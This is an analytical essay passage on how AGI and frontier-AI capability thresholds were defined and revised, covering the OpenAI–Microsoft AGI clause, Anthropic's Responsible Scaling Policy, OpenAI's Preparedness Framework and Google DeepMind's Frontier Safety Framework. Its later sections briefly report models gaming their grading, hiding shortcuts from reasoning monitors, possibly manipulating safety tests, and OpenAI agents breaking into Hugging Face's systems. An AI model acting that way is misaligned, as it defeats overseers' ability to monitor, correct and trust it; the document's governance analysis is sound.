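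Forecasters who relied on the Loebner Prize had a worse problem, because the prize held its last contest in 2019. Metaculus also asks when the first "weakly general AI" will appear, and one of its four criteria is a Turing test equivalent to the one for Loebner's silver medal. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) judged this the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent trying to make the machine fail. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, as "Ambiguous" after only five people had made forecasts.

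### A licence that would end with AGI

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". Once OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to its technology would end. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause through these versions:

| Date | What counted as AGI | Who decided |
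|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Charter's definition, as far as the public knew | OpenAI |
| 2023 (reported in 2024) | Systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | A contractual definition the companies did not publish | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel |
| April 2026 | No longer relevant to the contract | Nobody |

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of its mission first published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This may be precise enough for a mission statement, but it leaves a lot of room for legal dispute. "Most" could refer to the number of jobs, the number of tasks or the wages people earn from them. If it refers to wages, an AI that was better than people at 60% of tasks would fall short if those tasks accounted for only 40% of wages.

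The definition mattered because the two companies wanted opposite verdicts. If AGI was declared, Microsoft stood to lose its licence, and OpenAI would regain control of its most valuable technology. The original clause was vague, and only OpenAI could invoke it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified*. Kurzweil had no comparable power to declare himself the winner of his bet.

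The profit-based definition gave Microsoft more protection, because OpenAI couldn't end the licence by declaring that a capable but unprofitable model was AGI. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. That total was about $100 billion.

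This replaced a test of ability with a test of profit, and a system could easily meet one and fail the other. If OpenAI and several competitors built systems that outperformed people at nearly everything, competition might keep prices so low that none of them could earn $100 billion. OpenAI would then have AGI under its Charter but not under its contract. AChatbot that was merely useful, but had enough subscribers, could meet the contract's definition but not the Charter's. The profit test also still required judgment, because the reported wording required only the *ability* to generate the profits. Someone would have had to decide whether a system that hadn't earned the money could do so.

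### The expert panel

Under the terms announced on 28 October 2025, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). The companies did not say who would choose the experts, what evidence they would examine or what definition of AGI they would use. The panel could act only after OpenAI made a declaration.

The new terms also greatly reduced what Microsoft could lose. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any models developed after AGI. A verdict of AGI would still end its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.

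The revenue share alone gave OpenAI a strong motive to declare AGI early and Microsoft a strong motive to dispute it. OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. The panel would in effect have decided who got $2 billion of every $10 billion that OpenAI took in, although Microsoft would have recovered some of any loss as a shareholder because it owned roughly 27% of OpenAI.

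The panel apparently never had to give a verdict. On 27 February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced that they had replaced the arrangement. Under the new terms, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and The Verge both took the quoted phrase to mean that the clause had ended.

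Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence and accepted a limit on OpenAI's payments to it. In return, OpenAI gave up the ability to stop paying by declaring AGI. OpenAI can now also sell its products through other cloud companies. Their agreement now depends on dates and a sum of money, which are much easier to check than whether a machine outperforms people at most work.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

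On 3 September 2026, a little over four months after the clause ended, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, closed a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying "I think we're there."

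When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), which quotes this exchange from The New Stack, concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. That seems a little harsh, since Brockman may well have believed what he said. But under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to an expert panel, with Microsoft's revenue share at stake. By September, he could give his opinion without affecting the contract.

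Even the definition of AGI was unsettled on the day. Constantin gave OpenAI's definition as systems generally smarter than humans, while Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the Charter's wording about economically valuable work. Astra's high scores in mathematics and science fit "generally smarter" better than they fit the Charter's definition, which requires evidence about people's jobs. OpenAI has a benchmark for economic work, but Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*, pointed out that OpenAI left the results out of the launch.

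## Anthropic's capability thresholds

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft no longer depends on whether a model counts as AGI, but developers are still supposed to add safeguards or stop when a model crosses a capability threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By July 2026 it had revised the policy eight times and logged each change, so anyone can see how the thresholds moved as Anthropic's models approached them.

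### The design of 2023

In Version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) loosely copied the biosafety levels that the US government sets for handling dangerous organisms. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, comes with precautions against misuse of a model and against theft of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would need the stricter ASL-3 precautions if it did either of these things:

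- It substantially increased the risk that someone would deliberately cause a catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already made possible.
- It succeeded at half of a list of tasks that tested whether it could gather resources and keep itself running without human help.

Anthropic committed to stop making its models more capable ("pause the scaling") or to delay releasing new ones if the precautions weren't ready.

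The tests had to trigger before a model became dangerous. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It planned to test after every fourfold increase, and to design the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model reached the warning level just after one test, the next test would come at about four times that level, before the sixfold margin ran out.

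Anthropic's policy also allowed it to overrule a positive result. If staff decided that a test had been too cautious, they had to pause training and get the board to approve a change to the policy before they could write new tests and resume.

Anthropic wrote in a footnote that its models could not acceptably pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

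### Fewer numbers

In the log of changes, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short of these rules in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and the tests in one area were not designed to give the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of this made its models much less safe, which seems plausible. Anthropic could identify the lapses so exactly because the rules contained numbers.

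Version 2.0, of October 2024, removed many of those numbers. Anthropic extended the three-month interval to six months and dropped the sixfold margin, saying that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise one. It also stopped specifying tests in advance. Staff would instead use the best tests available at the time to make a written case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or trigger too early.

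Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed the threshold for self-sufficiency to a "checkpoint". Version 1.0 had required ASL-3 precautions for a model that succeeded at half the listed tasks. Anthropic later concluded that such abilities did not call for ASL-3, so Version 2.0 required only further testing and faster preparation.

In one respect, the new design was stricter than most rules for passing a Turing test. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to "act as though" the model had crossed it. Poor evidence would therefore leave the developer paying for the safeguards, whereas under Jones and Bergen's criterion a small experiment made a pass more likely.

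### Weapons and an entry-level researcher

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force when a model first came close to a threshold. A model reaches the policy's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, CBRN-3, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic would compare what attackers could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had money and up to a year but no expertise.

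Anthropic conceded that this comparison is hard to make in practice. The policy also contains two versions of the threshold. In the main table, the model must help people create or obtain weapons *and* deploy them, but in the appendix, helping with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them is enough. A model that could help someone grow a pathogen but not spread it would cross the threshold in the appendix and might not cross the one in the table. Anthropic keeps a more specific list of worrying abilities but considers it too sensitive to publish.

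A model would cross AI R&D-4, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. This tests whether a machine can take a human's place, and "remote-only" excludes anything that needs a body, much as Turing's teleprinter did. But the model doesn't have to pass for a person. A model that did a week's work in an hour would be recognized as a machine in Turing's game but could easily meet this threshold.

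Anthropic left open many of the same questions as Turing did:

- **Which human?** An entry-level researcher could be the weakest recent recruit or a typical one, and the standard changes whenever Anthropic hires differently. The job changes too. If junior researchers hand their routine coding to Claude and spend their time on what it does badly, "the work of an entry-level researcher" becomes harder to automate with each new model.
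- **Which tasks?** "Fully" seems to mean all of them, but researchers make mistakes as well. If a model has a 95% chance of completing each of 20 tasks in a week, it will get through the week without a failure only 36% of the time (0.95<sup>20</sup>). Whether that is good enough depends on how often a new recruit fails, which the policy does not mention.
- **Who judges?** Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They consult other staff and outside experts, then share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees parts of the company's governance.

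Anthropic had a simpler way to rule out that a model had reached the threshold. If the model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, Anthropic could safely assume it could not replace a researcher. Once a model could do those tasks, Anthropic had to answer the harder question of whether it could replace a researcher.

The next threshold, AI R&D-5, has a number attached. Anthropic estimated that effective compute for the leading models grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, by multiplying growth in computing power, better algorithms and improvements made after the main training:

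4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

A model would cross the threshold if it led to two years of such progress in one. That is 35², or 1,225-fold growth, which Anthropic rounds to about 1,000. The threshold is much less precise than it looks, because the factor of 3 in that 35 is an informal estimate and squaring the total magnifies any error. If the true factor were 2, two years of progress would be about 550-fold growth, and if it were 4, about 2,200-fold.

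### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 with Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement to 22 May. The company had begun preparing early. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require ASL-3, but it expected that one of the next models might.

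Anthropic applied stricter protections to Opus 4 without announcing that the model had crossed a threshold. It wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them, and that it might remove them if further tests showed that it didn't. The protections included classifiers, which are separate AI models that check users' questions and Claude's answers and block help with weapons. Anthropic also put in place more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights. Because the weights are a large file, these limits make them slow to steal.

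This is the best evidence in favour of the policy's design. Anthropic introduced safeguards without needing proof that Opus 4 was dangerous, even though the safeguards used computing power and sometimes blocked harmless questions. It had decided in advance what to do when it was unsure and followed that plan, whereas organisers of Turing tests argued for years over whether an "unsure" should count as a pass.

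Eight days before the announcement, however, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. Version 2.2, effective 14 May, excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who had or could request access to systems that process model weights. Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, welcomed the new protections but objected to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" so that the company could meet its requirements.

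"Quietly" is a little unfair, since Anthropic recorded the change in the policy and gave reasons. It argued that the danger from weapons at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards, than through theft by one of the few employees able to do it. This is a reasonable argument about likelihoods, although an employee who stole the weights and put them online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. The argument doesn't explain why Anthropic made the change only in the week before it first had to meet the standard.

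On 31 March 2025, in Version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic had also withdrawn a 2023 commitment to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. Its reason was that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article first published that May in the newsletter Obsolete, accused the company of releasing a risky model without meeting requirements it had previously promised to meet. One reader asked whether Anthropic had technically broken the promise, since it was only treating Opus 4 as if it had reached ASL-3. The policy gives no clear answer, because Anthropic can keep ASL-3 protections on a model for as long as it is unsure whether the model needs them, and never officially determine that it does.

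### Ruling out a threshold by judgement

By early 2026, Anthropic was having the same trouble with AI R&D-4, its entry-level researcher threshold. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

If a model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and how the company had reduced them. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 with the February announcement. This was a sensible response to an unreliable measurement, because the most important safeguard no longer depended on the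 result.

The biological tests had also stopped giving clear results. In the announcement of Version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explains that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high, since answering questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

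Anthropic had expected its capability thresholds to be moments when the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. In practice, it was often unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, a situation it calls a "zone of ambiguity", and it struggled to persuade others with such uncertain evidence.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. Until then, the policy had required a pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new version separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now among the industry recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these alone.

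Besides the ambiguity of the thresholds, Anthropic's main reasons were that governments had been slow to act on AI safety and that a single company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the most capable models. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

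Anthropic also argued that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This reversed its position in the 2023 footnote. The change was gradual, since Version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

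The new policy still contains commitments to delay, but they depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated research, in two situations:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

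Suppose three companies are about to build such a model and one of them is careless. Neither commitment applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and not every competitor is safe. One careless competitor is enough to free Anthropic from any duty to wait, even though the risk would be greatest then.

Anthropic has replaced the old rules with a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding", and a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover all its public models and some internal ones, and must explain why the benefits justify the risks. They can include evidence that a yes-or-no threshold would leave out, but they also make it harder to say in advance how much risk is too much.

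### How the research threshold moved

The entry-level researcher disappeared from the policy two weeks after Anthropic had admitted that it was struggling to rule that threshold out. The immediate effect on safeguards was small, because Anthropic already had ASL-3 security and was already writing the sabotage reports. But nobody will now have to decide whether Claude can do a junior researcher's job. The threshold that remained was closer to the old AI R&D-5, and Anthropic kept rewording it:

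| Version | What would count as crossing |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Automating the work of an entry-level researcher or, at a higher threshold, greatly accelerating AI progress |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | A doubling of progress in AI's overall capabilities, not just of researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or doubling the rate of progress in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration |

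The July wording, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), settles some questions the earlier wording left open. The models must now replace the company's entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost. Under the alternative test, progress must be twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI, and automation must plausibly be largely responsible.

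Anthropic also considered a case, raised in discussion, in which a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress but AI tools double it back to its previous level. Anthropic would not count this as dramatic acceleration, even though progress is twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, because the trend might just continue. The company is trying to identify the point at which AI begins to improve itself faster and faster, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

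The weapons thresholds changed as well. Version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from them. A model crossed the threshold for new kinds of chemical or biological weapon if it could "significantly help" with one "far beyond" COVID-19 in its effects. Since May 2026, harm comparable to COVID-19 has been enough, but the model must also be able to stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, and take the team from design to deployment. This requirement is much stricter than "significantly help", so a model that made such a specialist twice as productive might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

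Anthropic still decides whether its own models have crossed a capability threshold. An outside review is required only if the company concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and also removes important information from the public report. As with OpenAI's expert panel on AGI, outside review used to depend on the company reaching its own verdict first. In April 2026 Anthropic partly corrected this by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request a review at any time.

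### Objections and replies

Critics of the rewrite focused on the lost commitment to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He describes flexibility as the basic principle of the new version and expects the exact wording to matter less than before.

Anthropic can fairly say that it never presented the policy as permanent, since version 1.0 included a procedure for changing it and the exception for emergencies. But Anthropic also wrote in 2023 that it expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a level or modifying a test, and said it would plan its finances to allow for a pause. Anyone who joined the company because of that promise had good reason to expect more than a right to be told when it changed.

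In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence to make clear that the new policy didn't prevent it from pausing whenever it thought this appropriate. The addition doesn't address Mowshowitz's complaint that the company no longer has to pause.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, had a different objection. In an article on the institute's website, she says Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" and that its policies had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm its products could do now. If she is right, restoring the old thresholds would not help much, because they never covered ordinary errors or fraud.

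### Risk ratings in 2026

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model Anthropic assessed under the new policy. *Section 2*, an outside summary of that part of the model's system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model), describes less emphasis on determining whether the model has crossed each threshold and more on the overall level of risk. Anthropic describes that level with terms such as "low" and "very low".

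Those words are hard to check. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because the summary rated the risk from misaligned behaviour, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, as "low" while the main text gave "very low". *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that by mid-August the company had raised its estimate to "low", the rating the summary had given by mistake, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. This showed that real incidents could change the estimate. But Axios also reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, and the policy does not specify a rating that would require it to.

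Anthropic had no plans to release "Model 2", the internal model that Axios mentions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz reports that it scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the newer Mythos 5. The drop between the two Mythos models suggests that a difference of a few points may not mean much. Version 3.4 doesn't name a test or score that would show that a model could replace the research staff, so the decision would be a matter of judgement even if a model scored much higher.

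In its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model remained "well below" its human researchers and engineers, and that tests by METR supported this. It added that the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends. The trend comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because those trends may already include a lot of help from AI, whereas the threshold compares progress with a period when AI contributed little.

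Such assessments could become less reliable as models improve. In 2023 Anthropic warned that a misaligned model at ASL-4 might be aware enough to hide its abilities in some tests. In Version 3.4, Anthropic writes that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing", and gives this as a reason it can't guarantee that it will always have a strong case against the risk of sabotage. It adds that once models reach the research threshold, they might do much of the analysis behind the risk assessments, so developers would have to consider whether the models had manipulated the evidence.

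Outside reviewers might catch some of these problems. Anthropic requires them to have experience with tests for dangerous abilities and no financial interest in the company. They can publish their disagreements with a risk report, but the policy gives them no power to block a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, just as they decided whether a model had crossed the old thresholds. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

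## OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's capability thresholds, and rules on changing them

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both companies have since rewritten their thresholds. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had for the first time reached the highest level in its framework, and released it two days later.

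### How OpenAI redrew its levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Staff would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in every category, once without its safeguards and once with them. OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated medium or below with safeguards, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below.

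The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has just two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model also requires them during development, and OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified them.

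One clear advantage of the old rule was that staff would run the same tests on the model with and without its safeguards, so any improvement would have to show up in the rating. Under the new rule, OpenAI decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An online analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, finds the new structure more sensible but objects that it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI has to be, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

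The thresholds themselves moved in both directions:

| Critical threshold | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Exploits unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help | Does the same in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Easier to cross |
| Biological weapons | Includes helping anyone at all to make a known weapon | Omits that condition | Harder to cross |
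| AI research | Does AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding a way to halve the computing power needed | Is a superhuman research scientist, or speeds up progress fivefold for several months | Harder to cross |

The old cyber wording was nearly impossible to satisfy, since a model that could break into everything except one obscure program would not have met it. OpenAI did not change the other way a model could reach Critical, which was to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

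Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, a model that enabled complete beginners to make a known biological weapon would have been rated Critical. Under the 2025 text, it would be rated only High, so OpenAI could keep developing it and could release it with safeguards.

OpenAI calls the fivefold speed-up in AI research a "lagging indicator". Its example is a generational improvement, like that from its model o1 to o3, made in four weeks. Three months at that pace would produce about three generations, so OpenAI might confirm that a model had crossed the threshold only after building far more capable ones. The other condition, a superhuman research agent, is supposed to give earlier warning, but the framework specifies no test for it.

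*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI may also relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Under the conditions in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had really changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

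These conditions rule out a secret adjustment, but the clause has the same weakness as Anthropic's commitments to delay. OpenAI's biology threshold compares a model with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, whereas the clause compares OpenAI's safeguards with what rivals have already released. If a careless rival raises the total danger, any further model adds a smaller share of it.

### From precaution to a measured crossing

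OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, which could use a web browser and other tools to carry out tasks. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was applying the safeguards as a precaution. It had announced its preparations a month earlier, as its models approached the threshold.

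Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which entrants break into practice systems to find hidden text, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI began planning "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels". In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, again without definitive evidence that the model could automate attacks from start to finish.

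Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI thus added safeguards in both areas before it could prove they were necessary. There is also no date on which anyone showed that a model had crossed either threshold.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, which it was still developing. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, this time citing specific results.

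Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public only between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

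Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an exploit that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

This is strong evidence of ability, but it falls a little short of the literal threshold. One browser and one operating system are hardly "many" critical systems, and the results don't cover flaws of every severity. OpenAI used its judgement and made the less convenient decision, although a company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have used the threshold's wording to do so.

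Whether OpenAI carried out the promised halt is harder to assess. It paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, but other work continued. The two-week pause in some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, came after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved in the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the threshold as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI restarted its largest postponed training run on 28 August.

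Development slowed and partly stopped. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when it had "specified" adequate safeguards, and the framework gives no test for that either. In April 2025, the framework contained no Critical standard. OpenAI defined many of the stricter controls in the weeks after the incident, when it already had a model that might need them.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September. OpenAI initially limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt were independent, someone who made 20 would still have an 83% chance of getting at least one past the model itself (1 − 0.915<sup>20</sup>). OpenAI therefore also uses other safeguards,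 including classifiers and extra restrictions on suspicious accounts. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these protections may interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind's framework defines critical capability levels (CCLs), at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company adds protections. The first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents.

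Like Anthropic in 2023, Google DeepMind wanted a safety margin, so it runs early-warning tests with an alert threshold below the critical capability level (CCL). In 2024 the company aimed to repeat the tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the cybersecurity alert without, in the company's judgement, reaching the CCL. The alert meant staff should test more often and prepare protections, whereas the same result would have been awkward to handle with a single pass mark.

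In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed the definitions of its CCLs to the threats that call for the strictest measures. It said it would continue to apply protections before models reached those levels. In April 2026 it added tracked capability levels in some areas, presumably for less extreme abilities. The current text is version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

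An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new levels an improvement but finds the governance section thin. Google DeepMind's staff still make the important judgements, with little accountability to anyone outside. The update also merged two risk areas, misalignment and machine-learning research, which makes results harder to compare with those from earlier versions.

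Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) applies the framework to one of the company's newest models. Google assessed Argon against its CCLs for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and had outsiders test it in the first three areas. Google also reported that Argon had not significantly accelerated the AI research process as a whole, and that people remained involved in the process although AI was automating some parts of it.

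Those findings are compatible with a great deal of automation. If AI made half of a research project ten times faster and didn't speed up the other half, the project would still take 55% of its original time. A company that looks only at overall speed could miss how much work its models have taken over, so Google's separate reporting on the parts is useful.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring when Google's tests tempted it to, though it occasionally tried to game its grading during training. The paper also reports that, in another training run, Google accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share taken without any mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would have thought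 the model had improved.

### Persuasion, manipulation and passing as human

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a similar risk, harmful manipulation, to its own.

OpenAI's 2023 scale compared models with human persuaders. A model was rated medium if its writing was about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, and high if it matched "a country-wide change agent". A critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The top two levels would be very hard to test, because no ethical experiment can measure whether a model could change a country's politics.

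By 2025 OpenAI tracked a risk only if it met five criteria: the route to harm had to be plausible, the capability measurable, the damage severe, the outcome impossible with earlier tools, and the harm either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet these criteria and would be handled through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

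The size of the harm was an obvious difficulty. A scam that took $1,000 from each victim would need 200 million victims to cause $200 billion in damage. Persuasion also tends to work gradually, which gives people time to respond. But OpenAI's fourth criterion takes cost and scale into account, and a model that can argue with millions of people at once for almost no money is new in both respects.

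Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported the removal of persuasion as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought that society's defences were necessary but did not excuse OpenAI from tracking the ability. He asked OpenAI's own model o3 to assess the company's reasoning. Its response described the argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category, OpenAI's label for risks it studies without setting a threshold. The model's assessment carries little weight, but a research category would have let OpenAI keep studying persuasion with little effort.

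Google DeepMind's CCL for harmful manipulation covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and so cause additional harm on a severe scale. In the October report, Google assessed Argon against this level at some length. The report also described tests of Argon's safeguards against misuse for weapons and cyberattacks, but no tests of safeguards against manipulation.

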